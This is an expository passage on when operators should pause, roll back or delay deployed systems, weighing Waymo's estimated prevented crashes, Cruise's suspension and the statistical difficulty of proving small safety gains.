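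Even when it is possible to withdraw a system, the people in charge may not want to. A company that does so loses revenue immediately and may lose customers to a competitor, while no one sees the accidents it prevents. After a long period without trouble, managers can also come to see the threshold for withdrawal as too cautious, much as successful flights reassured NASA about the shuttle. Writing the rule down helps, but a company can usually change its own rule. The rule is more likely to hold if someone outside the company can enforce it, as California did by suspending a permit.

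### Pausing and the cost of delay

Suspending a system that prevents accidents also harms people. When its cars were driving just over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented about one crash with serious injuries every eight days. At that rate, a six-month suspension would have led to about 23 more such crashes. This assumes that average human drivers would have driven the same miles. Some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home instead, so the increase would have been smaller.

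Engineers can roughly calculate when a pause is worthwhile. Suppose they suspect a fault in a new release and need a fortnight to investigate. Suspending the service for that time would allow about 1.75 crashes that it would otherwise have prevented. Continuing would cause 20 extra serious crashes if the fault is real. Suspension is therefore the better choice if the probability of a real fault is above about 9 per cent. As in robust decision making, the engineers do not need an exact probability.

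Returning to the previous release is often better than either choice. If that release does not contain the suspected fault, the cars can keep preventing accidents while the engineers investigate. The operator could also avoid the roads or hours where the fault matters. If a developer keeps its last good version ready for use, people are more likely to obey a stopping rule because doing so is much less disruptive. Returning to an earlier release does not help if the fault has been there all along, as it was with Cruise's response to a person under the car.

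The argument against delay can also apply before a system's first release. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This reasoning is sound if the cars really are safer. But Kalra and Paddock found that confirming a small improvement in the death rate takes billions of miles of driving, so a regulator following this reasoning could not tell a slightly safer car from a slightly more dangerous one until people had used it for years. Waymo's case for staying in service is much stronger, because its measured advantage is large and the crashes used to measure it happen often enough to establish it.

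The case for delay is strongest when the possible harm is permanent and the benefit will still be available later. Postponing a more capable chatbot by three months makes its users wait that long for better answers, but a weapon recipe cannot be withdrawn once it is published. When a medical model could save patients now, a limited release to a few hospitals may be better than waiting or releasing it everywhere. Caution might also have served Cruise's own interests. Keeping its cars still after a collision until someone had checked underneath would have taken a few minutes each time, and might have avoided the suspension that permanently ended its driverless service.
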